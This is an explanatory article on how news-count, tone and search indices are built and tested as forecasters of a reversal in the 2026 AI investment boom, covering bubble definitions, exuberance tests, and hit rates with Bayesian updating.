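# How well news counts and sentiment indices forecast reversals in AI investment

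## What the indicators measure and what they are asked to forecast

A media-narrative indicator is a number, computed from the text of news articles, that tracks how much or how favourably the press discusses a subject. The simplest kind counts the articles that contain a phrase such as "AI bubble", as a share of all the articles a newspaper published that month. Economists like these indicators because news arrives every day, while most economic statistics arrive weeks or months late. Some economists use them only to describe the present state of the economy. It is harder to use them to warn of a reversal, meaning a large, lasting fall after a boom. In 2026 the boom of interest is in artificial intelligence, where companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres.

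Larsen and Thorsrud (2019), in *Business Cycle Narratives*, follow the economist Robert Shiller in using "narrative" to mean a simple story, or an easily expressed explanation of events, that many people want to pass on. Researchers turn such stories into numbers in several ways. A news count is the number or share of articles that contain a chosen word or theme. A tone index, also called a sentiment index, measures how positive or negative the wording of articles is, often by checking each word against a prepared list. A topic model is a statistical program that groups articles into themes based on which words tend to occur together, so nobody has to choose the keywords beforehand. More recently, researchers have had large language models score the articles. In one project described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, a researcher gave GPT-3.5 random articles from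 *The Wall Street Journal* and used its responses as a stand-in for people's expectations. A related measure, the count of web searches, shows what the public looks up rather than what journalists write.

These numbers measure talk and include no prices, profits or chip orders. Larsen and Thorsrud justify measuring talk with an explicit assumption that the more the media write about a topic, the more likely it is to matter for the economy now or later. They also accept that speculative stories, and even stories about events that never happened, count the same as accurate ones in the data. Whether the assumption holds for the end of a boom has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as the end.

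### Share prices, funding and construction

Three things can fall when an investment boom ends. Share prices are what buyers pay for a piece of a listed company. Outside funding is the money that companies raise from investors and lenders rather than earn from customers. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as railway track, optical fibre, chips and data centres.

Share prices, startup funding and capital spending turn at different times because investors and companies can reverse some decisions faster than others. A shareholder who loses faith in AI can sell within a minute. A startup that raised money in the spring isn't affected by investors' growing wariness until it needs its next round. A company building a data centre has already signed contracts for land, power and equipment, and a half-built data centre is worth very little, so the company will usually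 finish it. Share prices should therefore fall first, startup funding some months later and capital spending last. In the British railway boom of the 1840s, the gap between the fall in share prices and the end of construction lasted years. Railway shares doubled between mid-1843 and the summer of 1845 and fell steeply that autumn, according to Campbell, Turner and Walker (2012), in *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, but the rail network kept expanding and was largely in place only by 1852.

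The autumn of 2026 makes a simple timeline of the same kind, still incomplete:

- On October 30, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the third-quarter capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. These are the main hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The total was over $210 billion, a record, and 84% more than a year earlier.
- On November 5, technology shares slumped. The Nasdaq index was down 5.2% at midday, its worst fall since April 2025, as Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, reported.
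- The same day brought a sign of strain in outside funding. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres, reached a record high, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).
- By November 25, the chipmaker Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its October peak. New figures that day showed the US economy growing at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, with business investment behind much of it. Both facts come from Bomey (2026), in *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades*.
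- On December 4, Nvidia fell a further 7.36% in one day, by the account in EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

Capex had not reversed at any point on this list. Dan Ives, a usually bullish analyst whom Oreskovic quotes, still expected Big Tech to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but he now expected growth in that spending to peak in 2027 rather than in 2028 or 2029. Whether AI investment had reversed by early December therefore depended on the measure. Share prices had fallen a long way, though nobody could yet know whether the fall would last. At least one large borrower looked riskier to its lenders, while construction was still growing.

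Construction matters most for AI development, because developers train and run their models on the chips that capex pays for. Those chips keep running when Nvidia's share price falls. If the fall doesn't spread to capex, shareholders lose money but research continues much as before. However, EconoFact, a site where economists explain policy questions, describes earlier technology booms, such as railways and the internet, as ending in a broad bust with a collapse of investment.

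Investors usually lose faith before capex falls, but other causes, such as limits on construction, can reduce capex even if share prices hold up. The November sell-off followed US midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres. Reuters cites analysts at the bank UBS who estimated that pauses in construction put at risk about 30% of the capacity the US was expected to add in 2028.

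Researchers who claim that an indicator "predicts busts" have usually tested it against share prices, because these exist for every trading day and go back many years. A few weeks' notice of a fall in share prices may be worth a lot to a trader, but it is much less useful for forecasting how much computing power AI developers will have in 2029.

### Shiller's claim about the press

The best-known reason to expect these indicators to forecast anything comes from Shiller, a Yale economist and 2013 Nobel laureate. In Shiller's account, a boom spreads like an epidemic. Prices rise, the press reports the rise, and some readers buy, partly out of envy of those who have already made money. Meanwhile, stories that seem to justify the higher prices draw in a wider class of buyers, and prices rise again. News coverage carries this process from one round to the next. Shiller has called the news media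 "fundamental propagators of speculative price movements", a claim that Campbell and colleagues quote and set out to test.

Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, treats investors as sane but open to persuasion, like an audience at a debate that is swayed first by one plausible theory of what shares are worth and then by another. The press is a more skilful debater than most. Journalists like to announce that an index has hit a record, although records are common and reporters hardly ever correct for inflation. They also like to hint at a collapse that people will remember for years. A count of the word "bubble" will therefore reflect journalists' taste for drama as well as any real danger.

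Shiller claims that the press propagates price movements, not that it starts them. In his account, the loop begins with a rise in prices. If the press amplifies booms, heavy and enthusiastic coverage should at first accompany further rises, perhaps for years. His claim is a reason to watch the news, but it can't be used to predict when a boom will end or to distinguish the last round of the loop from an earlier one.

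### Which moves first

If a tone index and a share index fall in the same season, any of three relations between news and prices could explain both declines. These relations differ in how useful they are to a forecaster.

News may lead prices, either because gloomier articles prompt readers to sell or because journalists notice trouble before most investors do. Today's articles would then help forecast tomorrow's prices. But there is a strong argument that the effect cannot be large over short periods. If a public index reliably predicted a fall next week, traders would sell this week, and the fall would come now. The economist Eugene Fama found in 1964 that the price changes of 30 leading US shares on successive days had an average correlation of only 0.03, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Shiller, who reports the figure, argues that it proves less than it seems to,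 because a market driven wholly by fads would also look almost random from month to month. Such tests can therefore hardly distinguish a sensible market from a foolish one. Shiller adds that returns are easier to forecast over long horizons than over short ones. If so, a news indicator has its best chance over years and its worst over the next few weeks.

News may instead follow prices, with reporters writing about a fall in shares after it happens. Campbell and colleagues found that the press responded to the market this way during the railway boom. In that case, a gloomy index records what has already happened. It can still look impressive in hindsight, because a lag of a few weeks is invisible on a graph that covers decades. It might even give real notice of a fall in capex, since construction turns much later than shares, but share prices would have given the same notice earlier and at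 no cost.

The remaining possibility is that news and prices both respond to the same events. The November sell-off shows how hard this can be to recognise. Americans voted on a Tuesday. On Wednesday the press reported that voters had turned against data centres, and shares rose. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that shares plunged on Thursday and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 4.4%. A researcher who compared Wednesday's headlines with Thursday's prices would find that news led prices by a day. But both responded to the vote, and the articles may have added nothing to its effect. When news and prices share a cause, an indicator is useful only if journalists report the event before investors have finished reacting to it. That seems more likely for things without a daily price, such as private funding rounds or planning disputes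 over building sites, than for the shares of closely watched companies.

The relation may differ by subject. Larsen and Thorsrud sorted the themes in their news data by how closely each was tied to the others. The themes that moved most independently were followed by lasting gains in productivity, so they seem to have carried real information about the economy. The themes most closely tied to the others showed no such link, and Larsen and Thorsrud think mood explains them better. News coverage may well precede economic changes on one theme and follow them on another, and a single index that adds the themes together will blur the difference.

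### A bubble, and the end of a bubble

Many of these indicators claim to detect a bubble, a word that economists use in several senses. The most exact one starts from fundamentals, meaning the profits that an asset can be expected to yield, discounted because money next year is worth less than money today. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the price as a sum:

P = F + B

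P is the price, F is the part of the price that fundamentals justify, and B is the bubble. An asset has a bubble if its price is high today only because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, an idea credited to the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

Nobody observes F. An AI company's shares may look overpriced because buyers are carried away, or because the analyst has underrated the company's future. Fama has long made this objection, and told an interviewer in 2013 that the word bubble "drives me nuts", as Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?* recalls. Fama also challenged other economists to predict the next bubble. News indicators leave this problem unsolved, because they track the kind of talk that accompanied past bubbles instead of estimating F. They may also be too coarse for AI. Wang and Chen argue that AI is several markets, with large and real profits in chips and much shakier valuations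 among startups, but a count of the phrase "AI bubble" combines them.

Even a perfect bubble detector could not tell investors when the bubble would burst. In the same model, investors will hold an overpriced asset only if they expect the bubble part to earn them a normal return, so today's B must equal next year's expected B, discounted. Suppose that investors require 8% a year, and that each year the bubble has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing to nothing. Then B must grow by 20% in every year that it survives, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. Someone who knew all of this would be certain that there was a bubble, but would put the probability of a burst within a year at 10% and the probability that the bubble would last five years at 59%. Selling at once would avoid a crash but forgo gains worth, on average, exactly as much. Real markets are messier, but research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues,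 which Wang and Chen cite, found a similar pattern: after a sharp run-up in an industry's shares, a crash becomes more likely, but average returns are not necessarily lower.

In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US central bank, wondered aloud about "irrational exuberance" in the stock market. Shiller (2005), in *Irrational Exuberance*, places that speech near the beginning of the boom, which lasted until 2000. The speech holds up well as a diagnosis, but it would have been wrong as a forecast of a reversal in 1997, 1998 or 1999. Shiller also does not consider a sudden, final burst essential to the idea of a bubble, and notes that the booms that broke in 1929, 2000 and 2007 had all reflated within a few years.

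An estimate that a market is in a bubble is easily confused with a forecast of when it will collapse, as coverage of a much-quoted study showed in late 2026. Marco Grotteria of London Business School, with Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge, built a bubble index from some 170 years of *The Economist*. Their method put the probability that AI was in a bubble in September 2026 at 97%, according to *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026). Two alternative models in the study gave about 40%, according to *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (Techkoll, 2026). These figures concern the state of the market at one date, and even a 97% probability of a bubble is compatible with either a crash next month or three more years of rising prices. On timing, the articles implied, on average over the whole period, a chance of about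 20% that a major collapse would come within six months. That is roughly four times the actual frequency of such collapses, according to a *Financial Times* column quoted in *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026). The 20% figure reflects journalists' habitual gloom and is not an estimate for 2026. Yet Wilkins's headline and the title of London Business School's own article, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), both treat evidence of a bubble as a sign that it is bursting.

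## Building an index from news text

To build an index from news articles, a researcher has to choose which publications to read, what unit to count, how to score each unit, how to compare scores across papers and years, and what level to call high. The best-documented example measures uncertainty about economic policy rather than bubbles. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built a monthly index of how often US newspapers discuss that uncertainty, and many later news counts use the same method.

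### Publications and units

Baker and colleagues built their index from ten leading newspapers. They also made a daily version from an archive of about 1,500 papers, and its monthly averages had a correlation of 0.85 with the ten-paper index. They rely on the ten for long comparisons because papers enter and leave the larger archive, so a rise over several years may only reflect a change in its mix of papers. To check for political bias, they built separate indices from the five most Republican and the five most Democratic papers. The two had a correlation of 0.92, so slant hardly mattered for this subject.

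Tetlock's *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* uses a single column, "Abreast of the Market" in *The Wall Street Journal*. Many investors read it, and its electronic archive went back further than any other stock market column's. However, its writer usually started work shortly before the market closed and explained what prices had done that day, so an index built from such a column is bound to follow prices to some extent. Most articles in general newspapers, by contrast, have nothing to do with markets. Researchers at Imperial College London found that counts of the word "recession" were especially useful when they came from specialist papers such as the *Financial Times*.

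An index can count words, sentences, articles or themes. Counting articles gives a passing mention of a bubble in the last paragraph as much weight as a long investigation of one, while counting words lets long articles dominate.

### Four ways to score the text

A keyword count scores an article one if it contains the chosen words and zero if it doesn't. Baker and colleagues require "economic" or "economy", "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and at least one of six policy terms, such as "Congress" or "Federal Reserve". To choose the policy terms, they had students read 12,009 articles and note which ones discussed policy uncertainty. They then tried about 32,000 combinations of 15 candidate terms and kept the one with the lowest combined rate of false positives and false negatives. They left out "tax" because it let in too many irrelevant articles, such as a report on bond prices that mentioned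 tax-exempt securities.

Anyone can repeat a keyword count and check why it includes a given article, but it misses many relevant articles. In *Narratives to Numbers*, Hartley (2025) trained language models on articles labeled by students. The keyword rule identified 45% of the articles the students had flagged, while the best model identified 82%. In monthly data for 2006–2012, the keyword index had a correlation of 0.24 with the students' judgments, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 for the language-model indices.

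Baker and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, 0.86, between their human and computer indices. Part of the gap probably arises because they compared quarterly values, which smooths out noise, and multiplied both series by the same computer count of articles about economic uncertainty, which makes them more alike. A keyword count may therefore be a decent guide to a whole quarter but a poor one to a single month.

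Word-list tone is typically the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones, divided by the length of the article. The method takes little computing and is easy to inspect, but it depends heavily on which words are on the list. For years, finance researchers used a list that Harvard researchers had developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, applied that list to 50,115 annual reports of US companies and found that 73.8% of the "negative" words it picked up were not negative in a financial context. The list includes "tax", "cost", "capital", "board", "liability" and "vice", so it counts each mention of a vice-president as negative. Other words on it, such as "mine", "cancer" and "crude", mostly identified a company's industry. An article about AI companies' capital costs would score as negative even if it contained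 no bad news.

Loughran and McDonald made a list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance, such as "litigation" and "misstatement". Companies whose reports contained more of these words tended to have worse share returns in the days after filing. The simple Harvard count did not show this pattern, but giving less weight to very common words removed most of the difference between the two lists. Tetlock found a short-lived link with share prices using the Harvard dictionary, so a noisy list can carry some information.

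Tetlock's procedure also avoids look-ahead bias, the error of testing a forecast with information that was not available at the time of the forecast. The Harvard dictionary sorts words into 77 categories. Tetlock found the weighted mix of categories that varied most from day to day, which turned out to track pessimism. The weights for each year came only from the previous year's columns, so a trader could have computed the same score at the time.

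A topic model needs no keywords. It treats each article as a mixture of themes, such as 60% semiconductors and 30% corporate borrowing. In *Business News and Business Cycles*, Bybee, Kelly and colleagues (2021) fitted such a model to 800,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1984 to 2017 and calculated each theme's share of news attention over time. An article about overpriced AI shares can count towards a relevant theme without using the word "bubble". But a person still has to decide what each theme is about, and a new subject may not get its own theme until journalists have written a lot about it. Fitting the model once to a whole archive is another source of look-ahead bias, because articles from 2017 affect the themes used for 1999.

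Language models interpret words in context, so unlike single-word scores, they can distinguish "lower inflation", which is usually good news, from "lower growth", which is bad. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, used FinBERT, a small model tuned for financial text, to label every sentence in 143,755 articles as positive, neutral or negative. They also paid 444 people to rate the tone of 588 of the articles. FinBERT's scores had a correlation of about 0.75 with the human ratings, a fairly small gain over the roughly 0.70 for word lists.

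The same paper also found that word lists almost completely fail to sort articles into positive, neutral and negative, but this is mostly because of how the test was designed. Mavillonio and colleagues called an article positive if it scored above 0.33 and negative if it scored below −0.33, whichever method produced the score. One of the two word-list indices only ranged from −0.18 to 0.25, so it could only ever call an article neutral. *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years* (2026) describes an earlier comparison by Shapiro and colleagues, who built a widely used daily index of US news sentiment. Shapiro's team had research assistants rate 800 articles and preferred its own word-based model to BERT, the language model behind FinBERT. On this evidence, language models are much better than keywords at recognising what an article is about, but at best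 slightly better than a good word list at judging its tone.

Larger models can process a whole article and answer a question about it, but someone has to check the answers. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) used three different models to label each article as dovish (in favour of lower interest rates), hawkish or irrelevant, and compared the majority label with the majority view of three human raters on a sample of 250 articles. Such checks cannot reveal whether a model's training on later events has affected how it labels old articles. The training data of a recent model includes many accounts of how the dot-com boom ended, which may affect how it labels an article from 1999. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) is one of a growing number of papers on this problem. One proposed remedy is to train models only on text written before a chosen date.

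### Normalising the scores and setting a threshold

Newspapers differ in size, and each one grows and shrinks, so raw counts are hard to compare. Baker and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

1. Divide the number of matching articles by all the articles that the same paper published that month.
2. Divide each paper's series by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, so that an erratic paper doesn't dominate.
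3. Average the papers.
4. Rescale the result so that its mean over a base period, 1985 to 2009, is 100.

Some foreign newspaper archives don't allow a count of all articles, so Baker and colleagues divided instead by the number of articles containing the word "today", which they assumed is common and neutral. Shapiro and colleagues also adjust their sentiment index because some newspapers are always gloomier than others and editorials differ from ordinary reports. They estimate these lasting differences and subtract them.

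The choice of base period can bias a historical test. An index that compares 1999 with the average for 1985 to 2009 uses ten years of news that had not been published in 1999. To avoid this, the researcher has to recompute the average and standard deviation at each date from earlier months only.

A language model gives each article a probability of being relevant, and the researcher sets a threshold for how high it must be for the article to count. Later, someone sets a second threshold for how high the index must be to count as a warning. Researchers can skip the first threshold and add up the probabilities instead, but Hartley found that this can distort a large index. If a model gives each of 7,000 irrelevant articles a 2% chance of being relevant, they add the equivalent of 140 articles to the total.

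The probability cut-off for including articles can also change what an index measures, and therefore whether it appears to be related to share prices. Hartley first used Baker and colleagues' keyword index for 1900–1950 and found, as earlier research had, that share prices tended to fall in months when policy uncertainty rose. With the language-model index, the link disappeared. It returned when Hartley kept only articles with a negative tone, then faded again as the cut-off rose from 0.40 to 0.90. The stricter cut-off removed much of the coverage of war and foreign affairs, leaving mostly routine economic news.

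### A worked example

Suppose that a newspaper publishes 8,000 articles in a month and that 120 of them mention an "AI bubble". The share is 1.5%. In the past it has averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The standardised score is

z = (1.5 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 3

so the index stands three standard deviations above its average. If monthly shares followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce a reading this high about once in 60 years. They don't follow one, because a story that fills the paper in one month often fills it in the next, so extreme readings are more common than the curve implies and tend to come in runs. The size of the publication matters as well. A magazine with 300 articles a month would normally have about two that mention the phrase, and five would be enough to push its share above 1.5%.

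Even in the large newspaper, the jump may not reflect a change in opinion. Suppose the paper published 800 articles about AI in an earlier month and 1,600 this month, while its total output stayed the same. If 7.5% of the AI articles mention a bubble in both months, the number that do rises from 60 to 120 because the paper is covering AI more.

| | Earlier month | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 8,000 | 8,000 |
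| Articles about AI | 800 | 1,600 |
| Articles that mention an "AI bubble" | 60 | 120 |
| Share of all articles | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| Standard deviations above average | 0.5 | 3 |
| Share of AI articles | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The index has risen from an ordinary level to an alarming one, but the share of AI articles that mention a bubble has not risen. New products, lawsuits or an election could have produced the extra AI articles.

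The best remedy is probably to divide by the number of articles about AI companies and their finances. Dividing by all articles about AI would be equivalent to what the researchers at Imperial College London did when they divided their count of "recession" by the number of articles about the US economy, but it can mislead in the other direction. If all 800 extra articles were about AI in schools and none mentioned a bubble, the share would fall from 7.5% to 3.75%, even though financial journalists were as worried as before.

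Dividing by AI coverage also discards the growth in coverage, which may itself matter because, in Shiller's account, heavy press attention helps keep a boom going. It therefore makes sense to report attention and tone separately. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (Cao, Shao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a "Hype Index", the share of financial news devoted to a company or sector, and a separate score for tone.

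### Other errors in news data

Changes at a newspaper can shift the index even if the number of articles it publishes stays the same. A new owner may expand the business pages and close the foreign desk, which would raise the share of articles about AI. A redesign may shorten articles, giving each one fewer chances to contain a particular word. The usual correction for differences between papers won't remove these effects, because it assumes that each paper's habits stay constant. A simple check is to leave out one paper at a time and see whether the index still rises.

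Syndication distorts news counts, especially in large archives. If 200 local papers print the same agency report about an AI bubble, a simple count records 200 articles, although only one journalist wrote about it. Removing the copies gives a better measure of what journalists think, but keeping them may give a better measure of what the public reads. The right choice depends on whether the researcher sees the press as a source of information or as a way that moods spread.

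Negation is mainly a problem for word lists. Loughran and McDonald note that companies often report bad news with negated good words, as in "did not benefit", which helps to explain why lists of positive words have been of little use. Some dictionaries also count negating words as pessimistic. Loughran and McDonald (2015) found that "not" and "no" made up over 45% of the pessimistic words that Diction, another general-purpose program, counted in annual reports.

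A count of articles that mention "bubble" includes denials as well as warnings. When a chief executive insists that AI is not a bubble, the article adds one to the count, just as a warning would. Denials are probably most frequent when many people are calling AI a bubble, so the count may still track how much people argue about it, but it can't show which side is winning. To find that out, a researcher needs people or a language model to sort the articles into warnings, denials and passing mentions.

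The tone of individual words and the general tone of the press both change over decades. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the words on Loughran and McDonald's negative list became less negative over time in annual reports. Van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues (2024), in *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment*, studied 170 years of US news and found that coverage had grown more negative in every state over the past half-century. An ordinary month today might therefore look like a crisis when measured against the average for the 1960s. A rolling baseline avoids this problem but hides any danger that builds up slowly.

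Older archives also need different vocabulary. For their index back to 1900, Baker and colleagues added words such as "commerce", "tariff" and "war". A search for early bubbles would have to include "mania". Keyword searches also miss words garbled by scanning errors. Of about 360 million digitised US newspaper articles, the keyword rule flagged 0.003%, while Hartley's language model flagged between 1% and 3%. The true figure is uncertain because the model was trained on articles that contained words for the economy and uncertainty, and it may flag too many articles of other kinds.

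### Web searches as a substitute

Google Trends, a free service that tracks how often people search for a term, is a common substitute for a news archive. Google samples searches and divides the number for the chosen term by the total for the same place and period. It then rescales the results from 0 to 100, with 100 as the highest point in the requested period.

This last step makes the numbers easy to misread. Suppose that "AI bubble" accounts for 2 in every 100,000 searches in August, the highest share so far that year, and 5 in every 100,000 in November. August will score 100 if a user requests data for January to September, but 40 if the user requests the whole year. Every request for a term with enough searches returns a 100, so that score shows only that interest was at its highest for the period requested.

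Researchers who need a longer daily series download data for overlapping periods and use the overlap to put the data on one scale, as in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026). Google (2025) has begun to offer some developers consistently scaled data, but only for the most recent five years.

Google Trends data have faults that rescaling can't fix. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) list several in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*. Google draws a new sample each day, so the same request can give different numbers on different days. It shows rare searches as zero to protect privacy. It also changed its methods in 2011, 2016 and 2022, so a rise across one of those dates may reflect the new method rather than more searching. In early 2024, the number of zeros in the paper's data jumped by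 40%. Forecasts of US flu hospitalisations that used the raw data were worse than forecasts that used no search data. After careful cleaning, the data improved the national forecasts by 58%.

Google Flu Trends, the best-known failure of search data, estimated the spread of influenza from searches and became less accurate over time, partly because people changed how they searched. *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026) concludes that search data should supplement other measurements, not replace them. Google Trends data also begins in 2004, so researchers studying investment booms can't use it to see what people searched for before the dot-com crash.

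## Defining a bust and scoring the warnings

Nobody can score the warning "AI will crash", because it leaves open what will fall, how far and by when. Given enough time, almost any such warning comes true. To test a news index fairly, a researcher first defines the event, then counts how often the index gave a warning before such events and how often it gave one at other times.

### Fixing the event

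*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) gives a clear definition of a bust in share prices. The researchers searched US records for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market, and found 40 such run-ups between 1928 and 2012. They count a crash if the industry's shares then fall by 40% or more from any point in the next two years. By this rule, 21 of the 40 run-ups ended in a crash. The two-year limit prevents someone who called a bubble in 1996 from claiming success when prices fell in 2000. It also excludes slow declines, so an industry that lost 20% a year for four years would not count, because it would be down only 36% after two.

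In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) instead studied the whole market and counted a boom as a bubble only if prices later gave back all its gains. In 394 months, prices were at least 50% higher than three years before. A full reversal followed within five years in 50 of these cases (13%), while another gain of at least 50% followed in 144 (37%).

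So one definition implies that about half of booms end badly, and the other implies about one in eight. The base rates, meaning how often each event happens regardless of any indicator, differ just as much. Across all US industries and months, the chance of a 40% fall within two years averaged 14%. Booms followed by a full reversal of the whole market made up less than 2% of the months since 1792.

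There is no equally standard definition for outside funding or capex, so a forecaster has to choose one and state it. For funding, a reasonable event might be a fall of at least a third from the previous peak in the money that AI companies raise over four quarters. Four-quarter totals are better than single quarters because one enormous funding round can make the following quarter look like a collapse. For capex, the event might be a fall of at least 20% in the hyperscalers' combined annual spending. Slower growth would not qualify, although it could easily bring down share prices. To count only lasting falls, the forecaster can require that the total stay down for a year, but then nobody can confirm a bust until a year after it began.

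### Dating exuberance from prices

Some economists use a statistical test to date the boom itself. The test starts from a simple model of prices:

price today = constant + δ × price yesterday + random change

If δ is 1, which statisticians call a unit root, the price follows a random walk, and past rises don't help to forecast the next change. Most unit root tests check whether δ is below 1, so that the price tends to return to some normal level. A right-tailed test checks whether δ is above 1, in which case the price is explosive, meaning the higher it has gone, the larger the next rise is likely to be.

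To date an episode, the researcher runs the test on an early stretch of data, adds one more day or month, and runs it again. Exuberance begins when the result first rises above a threshold and ends when it drops back below it. *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2009) used this method to date the start of exuberance in the Nasdaq to June 1995, before Greenspan's remark about irrational exuberance and nearly five years before the index peaked.

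The original method assumes that prices are equally volatile throughout. AI shares are not, and a test that ignores this can mistake a few turbulent months for explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, developed a version that allows volatility to change. They also require the result to stay above the threshold for two months, which removes brief spikes but delays the signal. They applied it to 12 large technology and chip companies and to the Nasdaq index, with these main results:

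| Shares | Period of exuberance |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | October 2025, still under way when the data ended in 2026 |
| TSMC (chip manufacturer) | September 2025, still under way |
| Micron (memory chips) | October 2025, still under way |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nasdaq index, 2020–2026 | None |
| Nasdaq index, 1990s | April 1995 to September 2000 |

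Nvidia's dates are approximate, since one of the paper's charts shows the episode running from January to August 2024. Sarkar and Wells found no sustained exuberance for Microsoft, Apple or Amazon. In a separate test of the whole period from 2022 to 2026, the older method flagged 11 of the 12 companies and the new one flagged six. Even six may be slightly too many, because about 10% of random walks would exceed the threshold, so chance alone should produce about one detection among 12 companies.

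The test detects the end of exuberance when a price stops accelerating, which is different from a bust. Nvidia's episode ended in September 2024, but its shares reached about $147 that November, and the peak before the 2026 sell-off came almost two years later.

Other researchers reach different results with similar tools. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in six of the seven largest technology stocks between December 2022 and January 2025. It used a later version of the original test that can find several bubbles in one series. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same version to monthly Nasdaq prices from 1975 to 2025 and found no explosive episode in the AI years. The papers used different spans of data, and the answer seems to depend heavily on such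 choices.

Chen and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. Suppose a new technology will make profits grow unusually fast for some years and then return to normal growth. Sensible investors will pay for those future profits in advance, so prices will accelerate as the period of fast growth approaches, even if nobody is speculating. They simulated bubble-free price histories of this kind, and the standard test wrongly reported a bubble in 93% to 100% of them, depending on how prices were measured, although its nominal error rate was 5%.

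Their remedy is to estimate how share prices were related to productivity, investment in information technology and patents during a calm period, and then to test only the part of the price that these factors don't explain. For the dot-com boom, the test finds exuberance from December 1999 to March 2000, although the result disappears under some other reasonable choices. For 2020 to 2025, almost every variant shows no exuberance in the Nasdaq. But the adjustment may hide a real bubble. If excited investors cause companies to buy more chips, those purchases count as investment in information technology and raise the estimate of what shares are worth. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a positive result as stronger evidence than a negative one. The problem is especially serious for AI, where the worry is that enthusiasm is driving the capex.

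These tests can therefore date past booms consistently. But a news index that matches those dates has only detected accelerating prices, so its ability to forecast busts needs a separate test.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that busts begin in 5% of quarters. A news index gives a warning in 80% of the quarters just before a bust and in 20% of all other quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, the results would be:

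| | Bust begins next quarter | No bust next quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 hits | 190 false alarms | 230 |
| No warning | 10 misses | 760 correct silences | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of busts that the index flagged in advance, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of quarters with no bust ahead in which the index gave a warning, here 190 out of 950, or 20%. Some writers instead use "false alarm rate" for the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong, which here is 190 out of 230, or 83%.

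A hit rate means little by itself, since an index that gave a warning every quarter would score 100%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the index in the table is right in 800 of 1,000 quarters, while someone who never predicted a bust would be right in 950.

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. In this example it is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so a warning is four times as likely before a bust as at other times. A ratio of 1 would make the warning worthless. The standard exuberance test comes close to that in the simulations by Chen and colleagues, because with a false alarm rate of 93%, even a perfect hit rate would give a ratio of only 1.08.

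### From a warning to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how far a warning should change someone's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Before the warning, the odds of a bust are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. The same calculation in probabilities is

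(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

If an index catches four busts out of five but also gives false alarms in 20% of quiet quarters, about five out of six of its warnings are still wrong, because quiet quarters far outnumber busts. For a bust to be as likely as not after a warning, the index would need a likelihood ratio of 19. At the same hit rate, it would have to give false alarms in only about 4% of quiet quarters.

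The chance of a bust before any warning matters as much as the index. If busts begin in 1% of quarters, or once in 25 years on average, the same warning implies about a 4% chance of a bust. In the original example, a quarter without a warning lowers the chance from 5% to 1.3%.

When the index stays high for a second quarter, the second warning mostly repeats the first, because high readings tend to come in runs. Applying the rule again would raise the probability to 46%, but that assumes the two warnings are independent. To find the actual probability, a researcher would have to measure how often two warnings in a row preceded busts, and there are seldom enough busts to do so.

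### Lead time and the cost of acting early

Lead time is the time between a warning and the reversal it warned of. Researchers have to set a maximum lead time, and their choice affects the score. If busts begin independently in 5% of quarters, the chance that at least one begins within two years is 34%. A commentator who always predicts a bust within two years will therefore be right about a third of the time by chance.

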